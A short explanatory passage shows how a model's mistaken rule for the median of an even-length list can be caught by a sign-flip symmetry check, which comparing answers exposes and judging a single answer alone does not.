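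The model might still detect the mistake by solving a related problem. Changing the sign of every number in a list should change the sign of the median. The model's rule gives 2 as the median of 1, 2, 3, 4, so it should give −2 for −4, −3, −2, −1, but it gives −3. Comparing the two answers using this symmetry would show that the rule is wrong, but judging either answer on its own, however many times, would not.
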